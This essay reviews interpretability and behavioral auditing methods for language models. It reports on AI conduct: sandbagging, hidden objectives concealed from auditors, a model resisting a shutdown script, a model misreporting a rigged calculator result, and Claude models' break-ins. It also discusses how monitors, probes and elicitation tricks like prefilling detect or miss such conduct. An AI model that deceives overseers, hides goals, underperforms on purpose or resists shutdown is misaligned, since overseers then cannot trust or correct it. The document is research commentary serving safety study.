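Here *d*<sub>i</sub> is the direction in which the first feature writes, and *u*<sub>j</sub> is the direction from which the second reads. When thousands of features share a few hundred dimensions, these directions can't all be at right angles, so unrelated features may have a large virtual weight between them. Such weights are called interference weights, and they are useless or even harmful to the model. In the toy network, where the researchers knew the intended circuit, they could use a weight's effect on the training loss to predict whether the weight belonged to that circuit.

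In August 2026, Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a tiny language model (one layer, 2.9 million parameters) trained on real text. The model could complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN." But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" was to the ending "utions," which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight usually had little effect because other parts of the model outweighed it, but whenever it did affect the output, it made the prediction worse.

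A researcher who explained the model by its largest weights would therefore have been wrong. In another case, the largest positive weights into a feature for line breaks in code came from a token's position in the text, so the feature appeared to depend on position. But position also affected the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly canceled out.

Turner and colleagues measured each weight's average effect on the model's output and removed those with the least effect. Removing 70 percent raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. But even this one-layer model would still have tens of millions of weights to interpret. Writing out every virtual weight had expanded its 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million, and in a random sample, 47.6 percent of the weights helped the model's predictions on average. The researchers thought that better measurements wouldn't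 reduce this number enough and that the field needed a better set of features. They also noted that their measurements would be hard to scale to leading models.

Developers could instead make a model easier to read by forcing most of its weights to be zero during training. Turner and colleagues describe work on such transformers, where sparser weights made circuits easier to interpret but reduced capability, though the trade-off was smaller in larger models. This trade-off resembles Breiman's Occam dilemma. Drori repeated the setup and found small, interpretable circuits that could still misrepresent the model's computation. Researchers can use a sparse model built for study to explain a widely used model only if they can show that the two work in the same way.

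### The return to neurons

Some researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped produce the early evidence for superposition, argued in October 2026 that he and others had misread it. In one famous example, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. He now says that nothing in the network reads the car feature back out of those neurons.

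Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) had one main job and another 7 percent had two related jobs. He described 2 to 4 percent as not yet understood. He warned that the figures depend on how many weak activations an auditor includes and on what counts as one job.

Two studies in November supported parts of this case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model was active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the Gospel of John. The prompts look unrelated, but the neuron added the token "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated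 concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

This result is narrow, because a neuron that responded to a cat in one picture and a car in another would still be polysemantic in the original sense, even though it would never contribute both concepts at once. The study also relied on the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some parts of the text can corrupt the J-lens, and they have built a more reliable version.

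In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of neurons by using them to make predictions, a standard Breiman would have recognized. They had AI agents experiment on neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. A second model, given only the description, distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Distinguishing them from closely related passages would be a harder test. The researchers also removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. They acknowledged that some neurons really are polysemantic.

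Their other main result was that setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the model's activations to zero on each run raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that these figures came from one model, and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the increase in loss within 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But because the largest model has many more neurons, it still needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. Even if every neuron had a clear description, an explanation of a single prediction would get longer as models grew.

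Using neurons would remove one source of conflicting explanations, since a model's neurons are fixed, while its features can change each time somebody trains a new autoencoder. Overdetermination would remain. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, because it recalled the fact through several paths. The neurons on those paths generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could read each path but would have to find all of them to predict the effect of removing one.

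## Which approach finds more when both get the same problem?

A fair comparison needs a problem with a known answer. Researchers usually create one by training a flaw into a model, then ask investigators who don't know what the flaw is to find it. This experiment is called an auditing game. Researchers can give investigators different sets of tools and count how often those using each set find the flaw.

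### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue high scores by exploiting the errors of a reward model, the program that rates a language model's answers during training. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the training began with synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so, so an investigator who noticed the chocolate had found a symptom of the underlying goal but not the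 goal itself.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioral attacks and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

The losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so the result is weaker evidence for studying internals than it first appears. Later work by Bricken and colleagues suggests that the data mattered more. They replaced the human teams with AI agents, which succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the first autoencoder had been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

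Their own results support that suspicion. When agents could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented study, they often searched for something like "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected misalignment to come from the later stages and mostly looked there. A keyword search in the right place was enough to solve the game, but it might not work outside one because, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out, the data behind a real flaw may be extremely rare, or no particular data may be responsible.

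### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried to solve the game from internals alone, with a natural language autoencoder. This tool consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation vector *h* and writes a short description *z*. The second sees only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ*(*z*) of the original activations. Training minimizes the average error of the round trip:

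loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with a few paragraphs of English in place of the list of features. The reconstructions scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving, so the researchers had to start from models already trained on summaries of ordinary text.

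For the game, they trained the autoencoder on generic text that did not include the invented study. An agent won if it established that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Agents with the new tool and no access to the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time, while agents with other tools, including sparse autoencoders, won less than 3 percent of the time. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found this behavior identified in one of them as a known reward-model bias.

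The improvement is large in relative terms, but the agents still failed at least 85 percent of the time, even with some help. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. When they tried a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The describing model was also a copy of the target, so it had been trained on the same invented documents and may have recalled them instead of reading the activations. The tool mainly helped agents connect the odd habits to a common cause, and didn't help them find significantly more of the habits.

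The descriptions also contain inventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the text the target was processing and found that a substantial share were false. More training did not reduce that share. Most of the false claims were roughly right about the theme but wrong in the details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning against a text, so it is uncertain whether these patterns hold for them.

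The researchers also compared the tool with reading what the model wrote. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations and looked for signs that it suspected a test. The tool's descriptions showed such signs in more than 5 percent of transcripts on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned testing. On a blackmail test, however, the model's own words revealed more than the descriptions did. One reason is that the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But even at tokens right next to the model's written remark about a test, the descriptions did not mention one.

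A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about activations instead of describing them unprompted. Making one takes fairly little computing: *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports 90 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 70 billion parameters. Judging its answers is harder, because activations carry a lot of information about the text that produced them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that a method could do well on earlier benchmarks for such tools without access to the target model's internals. A high score on those benchmarks is therefore not evidence that a tool reads anything beyond the input.

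The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues slightly reworded their questions, their oracles' scores shifted by up to 10 percent. One oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

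### AuditBench

The hidden-objective game involved only one planted flaw. To compare tools across many flaws, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 behaviors, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 documents describing it, and combined each method with two kinds of training against confessing.

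The investigator was an AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each condition had 896 runs, 16 on each target model.

Three of the black-box tools exploit how a chat model produces text. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the target's answer and the target continues it. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. With text completion, the target continues text that isn't formatted as a chat. In the automated versions, a second model wrote many varied prompts for the technique and returned all the results.

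| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Ordinary chat reliably exposed behaviors such as flattery and self-promotion, which appear in everyday answers. The white-box tools helped on one group of models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the five tools averaged a success rate of 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, which explicitly penalized confessions, agents with white-box tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than agents without them.

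The black-box lead also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Automated text completion succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models trained on documents about their own flaw. Such a model is likely to write more of these documents when given raw text to continue. As in the hidden-objective game, the winning method recovered the training data, here through the model's outputs. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

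The black-box tools also had better prompts to work with. The sparse autoencoders and activation oracles read activations from 50 generic prompts, whereas the automated black-box tools generated new prompts and accepted hints from the agent. If a flaw appears only when someone mentions a certain subject, activations from prompts on other subjects may contain no trace of it. Some of the black-box advantage may therefore come from better prompts, which is the kind of uneven effort Efron warned about in comparisons of statistical methods.

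The most effective tool depended on the behavior being investigated. One set of models criticized proposals to regulate AI. On one of these models, the agent identified the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with automated prefilling. Another set gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped with this behavior, but with automated user sampling the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. When these models had to write the user's part, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, which the agent then investigated.

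Agents often had good evidence and failed to use it. On a model that wrote programs to fit the test cases, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models toward honesty hurt the investigations, because the steered models confessed to misbehavior they did not have and the agents pursued these false leads. The benchmark results therefore depend on the agent as well as the tool, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable agent.

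### Secrets and hidden abilities

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested the argument that looking inside a model should help because a model that uses a secret must represent it somewhere, even if its answers deny it. They trained some models to tailor their advice to a user's gender, some to give hints about a secret word, and some to obey an instruction written in code. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret from a single exchange.

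On ordinary questions, where the target used its secret, information from its activations improved the guesses in most settings. The researchers extracted this information with sparse autoencoders and with the logit lens, which decodes middle-layer activations as though they were the model's prediction of the next token. Information extracted the same way from the original model, before it was trained to have the secret, mostly did not help, so the signal came from the planted secret.

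Black-box methods did better when the questions asked for the secret directly. Prefilling, which makes the target begin its answer with words such as "My secret is:", revealed the user's gender or the coded instruction more than 90 percent of the time. White-box tools helped less here because a model can refuse a question without internally representing the secret, so its activations contain little evidence of it. Nearly every method failed to reveal the secret word. Prefilling and user sampling count as black-box here, but they require control over the format of the conversation, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow and not every outside tester has.

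The results were very different when the flaw was a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, to detect sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. A red team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models, using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception.

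The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers. Calling every model honest would have given three correct answers. The transcripts were misleading because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's outputs, so their mistakes looked ordinary. Probes did much better and indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tasks. But double negatives, another of the planted habits, also triggered the probes, and the blue team found the probes' results hard to trust.

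In a second phase, the blue team could train the models on a few correct answers. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance on that test. Some honest models improved too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. This method requires changing a model's weights but doesn't explain them, and its only evidence is the test scores before and after training. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to detect sandbagging, and can instead train the model on the task before measuring its performance. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, but warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

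### Detectors

Monitoring is a narrower problem because a monitor only has to sort harmful text from harmless text. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared two ways of using activations to spot users with harmful intentions. An ordinary probe, trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect, even on attacks unlike those in its training data. Probes built from about 20 sparse-autoencoder features did well on data like their training data but clearly worse on unfamiliar attacks. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it worked from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information needed to detect harmful intentions.

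Both detectors used white-box access, so the result doesn't favor black-box testing. It is closer to Breiman's original dispute, because a plain classifier fitted to labeled cases beat one built from parts people could interpret. But it doesn't fit his Occam dilemma, because the more accurate detector was a simple logistic regression.

Shone and Dunlap tried using individual neurons as detectors, which requires no labeled examples, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026). The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Using neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons may therefore be most useful against a new kind of harm, before anyone has collected examples of it.

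Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the original versions, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. An outside auditor may not have a copy of the original model, just as they may not have access to training data. Shone and Dunlap used the same comparison to test methods of "unlearning," which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about hacking. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead. An auditor can't tell from a low score on a hacking test whether the knowledge is gone or hidden, for the same reason that the blue team couldn't tell a sandbagger from a weak model by its answers.

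### The shutdown case

Simple methods are sometimes enough to explain a model's behavior. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with a script that was about to shut down their computer while they still had math problems to solve. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of them, and its behavior looked like an instinct for self-preservation. Two members of DeepMind's interpretability team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, began by reading the model's chain of thought. They found that it was trying to finish the problems and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, the model stopped resisting.

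The change of prompt is the stronger evidence because it was an experiment. A model determined to survive should have kept resisting, while one confused by conflicting instructions should have stopped. The researchers didn't need the model's weights for any of this. But no other team studied its activations, so the case shows that black-box methods were sufficient, not that they were better than an alternative. The first step also relied on written reasoning that revealed the model's aims. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the same investigation might be harder to start today.

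### Results by type of problem

| What investigators had to find | What worked best | What worked less well |
|---|---|---|
| A habit visible in everyday answers | Ordinary chat | Extra tools were seldom needed |
| A flaw described in the training documents | Searching the documents, or automated text completion | Sparse autoencoders trained on other text |
| A fact the model uses but denies knowing | Prefilling, for two of three kinds of secret | Logit lens and sparse autoencoders |
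| A hidden ability | Training on a correct answer | Probes, then transcripts and prompting |
| A known kind of harmful text | A probe trained on labeled examples | Sparse-autoencoder features |
| The motive behind odd habits, without training data | Natural language autoencoders, though they usually failed | Chat and sparse autoencoders |

Black-box methods did best when some prompt could make the model show its flaw. White-box methods did better when the outputs gave little evidence of the flaw, as with the sandbagging models, or when the question was about the model's motive.

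Nearly all of this evidence comes from planted flaws, which can be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. In an early version of Cywiński and colleagues' study, white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. Most of that advantage went away when the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data during training. AuditBench showed that training on documents gives black-box methods a similar advantage.

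Planted flaws can also be unusually hard to find. Taylor and colleagues' red team designed its models to defeat the blue team and trained them directly to underperform, so the models could do so without reasoning about it in writing. A model that developed sandbagging on its own might reveal it in its chain of thought, or might adapt to resist detection.

These biases affect the two approaches differently, so they don't cancel out. In AuditBench, changing the training against confessing moved white-box tools from ahead of ordinary chat to behind it. Methods could therefore rank differently on natural flaws than in any of these games. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle the serious failures that behavioral methods miss.

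Anthropic found two faults that nobody had planted while preparing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Natural language autoencoders showed that the model was representing Russian well before anything in the message suggested that language. The researchers then suspected, and found, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In the other case, automated behavioral tests caught the model reporting 491 without mentioning that its calculator, which the testers had rigged, had returned 492. The autoencoder's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and a separate circuit analysis supported this. In both cases, the model's behavior exposed the fault, its internals suggested a cause, and the researchers confirmed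 the cause by other means. Nobody tried to diagnose the same faults without white-box access, so we don't know how much time examining the internals saved.

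## Are there two rival research communities in alignment?

The researchers who diagnosed those two faults in Claude Opus 4.6 used both behavioral tests and interpretability tools, which we wouldn't expect if the two approaches belonged to rival communities. Alignment has two research traditions with different origins and habits, but they share employers and authors. The sharpest arguments of 2025 and 2026 were about how to study a model's internals, not whether to test its behavior.

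### Separate beginnings

People studied what neural networks learn long before anyone called it mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues begin their history in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out which functions certain networks could represent. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network's units could learn recognizable features. Between 2016 and 2019, language researchers used probes to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as sentence length. They also tested the grammar of early language models behaviorally, using specially chosen sentences, so the two approaches developed together in that field.

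Researchers who worked on images asked similar questions, but mostly as a separate group. Today's mechanistic program comes largely from them. Chris Olah and colleagues published pictures of the features in image networks in the online journal *Distill* from 2017, and in 2020 they proposed to explain networks as circuits of such features. Elhage and colleagues extended the program to language models in 2021. They aimed to reverse-engineer a model's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). They hoped this would explain known safety problems and perhaps even anticipate those of models not yet built.

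The main evaluation organizations are younger. METR began in 2022 as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became independent in 2023. The British government set up what is now AISI the same year. Both test models that other organizations built, so black-box methods were a natural place to start. Their history is less well documented than interpretability's. Behavioral testing is much older than either organization, and every AI developer does it, so it probably has no founding group comparable to Olah's.

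### Teams, outlets and people

Anthropic divides the work between teams. Its *Research* page lists Alignment (50 posts), Frontier Red Team (39) and Interpretability (35) separately. According to its *Alignment* page, the alignment team's work includes testing whether models stay honest and harmless in a broad range of circumstances. The alignment and interpretability teams also have their own websites. The interpretability team publishes long papers on its site, along with *Circuits Updates*, which include minor findings that the team expects never to write up as a paper.

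The teams still publish together. The paper on natural language autoencoders by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues appeared on the interpretability site, but one of its co-authors, Samuel Marks, had led the work on the hidden-objective game. The paper uses that game to evaluate the new tool. Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons, in turn, appeared on the alignment team's blog.

Organizations overlap in a similar way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets out a research agenda for the field. Six of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which is best known for testing whether models deceive and scheme, and one, William Saunders, worked at METR. Apollo had its own interpretability researchers at the time, so this mainly shows that an evaluation organization can do mechanistic work too. Bilal Chughtai, one of the six, later co-wrote the Google DeepMind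 post announcing that team's change of direction. AISI is a testing body, but it used probes in its contest to detect sandbagging.

This evidence covers only a few well-known organizations and a handful of people who have moved between the two groups. Neither group has a reliable head count. Anthropic's post counts are a poor substitute, because one post may be a short note and another the result of a year's work, and many people who run evaluations may publish nothing. Anyone counting would also have to decide where to put someone like Marks.

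Some of the rivalry is commercial. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, criticizes OpenAI's testing of a ChatGPT update in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. The update made the chatbot flatter users extravagantly, and although OpenAI had tested it before release, the problem became apparent only when users complained. Goodfire blames a process that gave OpenAI little insight into what it was changing inside the model. The case is fair evidence that OpenAI's tests were inadequate, but it doesn't show that examining the model's internals would have caught the flattery, or that better behavioral tests would have missed it. In AuditBench, ordinary chat was enough to expose flattery reliably.

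### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 1, 2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced that DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how a network works. The team would instead try to solve problems standing in the way of making advanced AI safe, choosing those where its members' skills gave them an advantage.

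The team starts from a "North Star," the safety goal that researchers care about but can't measure directly. They then choose a proxy task, an objective task on which they can measure progress now. They ask whether success on it would convince them that they had come closer to the goal, and if it wouldn't, they look for a different proxy. They also favor what they call method minimalism, trying the simplest method first and turning to elaborate tools only if it fails.

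The team's worked example of such a project is suppressing evaluation awareness. The goal is to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. One possible proxy is whether a method works on the models that Hua and his colleagues trained to act differently under evaluation. A minimalist would try changing the prompt before steering the activations.

Proxy tasks have some of the advantages of the common task framework that Donoho described, since a researcher quickly finds out whether an idea helps. But they usually have no referee and no dataset that everyone has to use. A team can choose a task that suits its tools, so its successes are harder to compare with other teams' successes.

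DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress mostly by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of active features. It found designs that reduced the error, but eliminating it seemed unrealistic, and the researchers couldn't say how much a partial reduction was worth. They wrote that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper on the method, they had learned little about whether it could make any activation readable.

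The researchers learned more from practical tasks than from measuring reconstruction. They had predicted, for example, that a detector built from readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Results on making models forget knowledge were similarly poor. Reconstruction scores could have kept improving for years without revealing these failures.

Another reason was that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding. The team's leading example was an experiment that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 using 14 directions and no general account of the network. The experiment doesn't fully support the team's conclusion that the true misalignment rate was roughly 8 percent, but this partial method still gave evaluators information they lacked.

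The DeepMind researchers could not rule out that the ambitious program would succeed with more time and money, and they did not ask others to stop. They said their own new program was no longer mechanistic interpretability. They considered it something broader, and cared less about the name than about using the skills that interpretability researchers had acquired. The next day, Nanda began his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with the case studies that had influenced him. A team like this may spend a week reading transcripts and changing prompts, as Nanda and Rajamanoharan did in the shutdown case, and never look at an activation.

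### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey wrote that the team's main aim had historically been to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

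Lindsey gives three reasons. First, outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so monitors will need to read activations. Second, Anthropic has a growing number of incidents to investigate, and it wants to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Third, alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Researchers therefore need to anticipate how training will affect a model in new situations.

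The two teams moved in the same direction for partly opposite reasons. DeepMind's researchers had found that simple methods, including black-box ones, often did as well as their elaborate tools. Anthropic's team expects black-box methods to get worse and wants interpretability to be ready when they do. Both reasons could be right, since the first is about past performance and the second is about performance on later models. But the first reason alone would support cutting back on white-box work, while the second supports expanding it.

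The Anthropic team is still pursuing what it calls the basic science of model cognition and generalization, and has added work that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction. For instance, a description of a model's beliefs about its surroundings might be useful even if nobody can list the components that produce those beliefs.

The break-ins by Claude models gave the team a practical use for such descriptions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) blamed the break-ins on poor operational security and on two faults in the models, biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also announced plans for METR to review the incidents independently. Anthropic's own September assessment used both edited transcripts and activations, so a reviewer of that evidence would need to understand both.

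### Discovery or steady improvement

Some people objected that DeepMind's announcement gave up too much. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, commented on the post that reasoning about impact and comparative advantage steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, while considering only plans that could work within ten years.

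Ngo's complaint went beyond interpretability. He thought a generation of safety researchers had adopted a "marginalist" outlook, looking for easy improvements and no longer trying to understand intelligence well enough to solve the problem. He called pragmatic interpretability another step in that direction, though a more principled one than his other examples.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, replied that some people believe such improvements can reduce the risk substantially. He wrote that not everyone agrees humanity is doomed unless somebody works out intelligence from first principles. He argued that the vast majority of progress is incremental, so anyone who thinks incremental work could succeed should generally prefer it.

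Neither argument has much evidence behind it. Newton and Darwin are famous because their curiosity paid off, and Ngo doesn't count the curious people whose work led nowhere. Shah doesn't support his claim about most progress, and even if it is true, the rare exceptions could matter more than all the rest. The disagreement depends largely on two questions. The first is how much time there is, since a discovery that takes 20 years won't help with systems that arrive in three. The second is whether small improvements can add up to enough safety, which they won't if a sufficiently capable model can defeat all of them.

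Another commenter objected that curiosity had also driven the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that deep learning took off when the field set this aside to improve scores that were easier to read. He admitted that it was easy to fit such a story to events afterwards. On his account, safety researchers who organize their work around measurable tasks risk giving up understanding for better scores, as deep learning researchers did.

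DeepMind's plan makes some room for curiosity by including exploratory projects that don't start from a proxy task, though researchers are supposed to ground them in something testable before long. Ngo's objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's horizon of 6 to 18 months, and less to the basic science Anthropic also does.

### Whether the program was a mistake

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the DeepMind team had changed course too late. He thanked Nanda for doing it openly, since "most people pivot quietly," and said he had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years. He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities. He also pointed to the 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, which argues that nobody can compress a very large network into a short explanation. He blamed the field's long dominance partly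 on a "genius worship culture" around Olah, and called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

Hendrycks recorded this view in his 2021 list, before anyone knew the results, so it is more than hindsight. But the outcome is less clear than he suggests. Researchers have not achieved full reverse-engineering, and sparse autoencoders disappointed as detectors, which supports him. However, ten of the 14 directions that Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from a sparse autoencoder, so the program contributed to the practical result that DeepMind's team admired most. No one can know whether the same people would have achieved more by doing something else. His hero-worship explanation is an opinion about a community, and his comment gave no evidence for it.

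### When the score improves and understanding doesn't

A different worry is that proxy tasks will replace the understanding they are supposed to support. yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, describes pragmatic interpretability as trying to learn about a model and to beat other methods on a safety task at the same time. In practice, he argues, the second aim displaces the first, because an improved score is the only kind of progress that others can easily see. Interpretability also has to compete with black-box methods, which avoid the extra work of using a model's internals. The research that survives is then whatever performs best on the task, which may not be what taught researchers the most.

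His complaint about the comparison is stronger for some purposes than for others. A developer who wants to catch a flaw should compare every available method, taking cost into account, and has no reason to favor one that uses the model's internals. But if a scientist wants to know how the flaw works, the black-box method may not explain that at all, so a method that uses internals hasn't failed just because it is worse at detection.

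yogesh's example is the work on natural language autoencoders, but this is not a pure case of chasing a score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported how often their tool won the auditing game, and they also checked its descriptions and found that many of the claims were false. Anyone who saw only the success rate would have missed this. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a better illustration of the danger, since without the runs with random features, the rise in misbehavior might have meant only that steering had damaged the model.

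The DeepMind researchers recognize that a proxy can mislead, so they ask in advance whether success on it would change their minds about the real goal. This helps only if researchers answer honestly, and a team that has already spent months on a task has a reason to say yes. Barez and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

### The case for the ambitious program

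*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original aim of fully understanding how networks work, and calls reports of its death "greatly exaggerated." The essay points to progress in finding simpler circuits that match the network more rigorously, including its author's own work on sparse circuits. It also makes the practical argument that people who understand a mechanism can more easily find out what is going on. This is plausible for cases like the multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku got wrong after a harmful sentence, where the answers alone were consistent with at least three explanations.

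Cammarata goes further and thinks full understanding may be much closer than the field had assumed. In 2019, he and Olah found the circuit that the field came to regard as the first example of superposition. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He now calls the earlier reading of the evidence a mistake, though he presents his October 2026 essay as a working hypothesis.

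Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image network that he and Olah studied in their early work. They had been able to make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn. He found 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

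He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they have too few neurons to represent them separately, the smallest versions should have mixed them the most. Instead, he found their neurons stood for broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. This was a real test of the superposition hypothesis because the result could have gone against him. But he ran it on an image network, and Cammarata was judging neurons he hoped to find readable.

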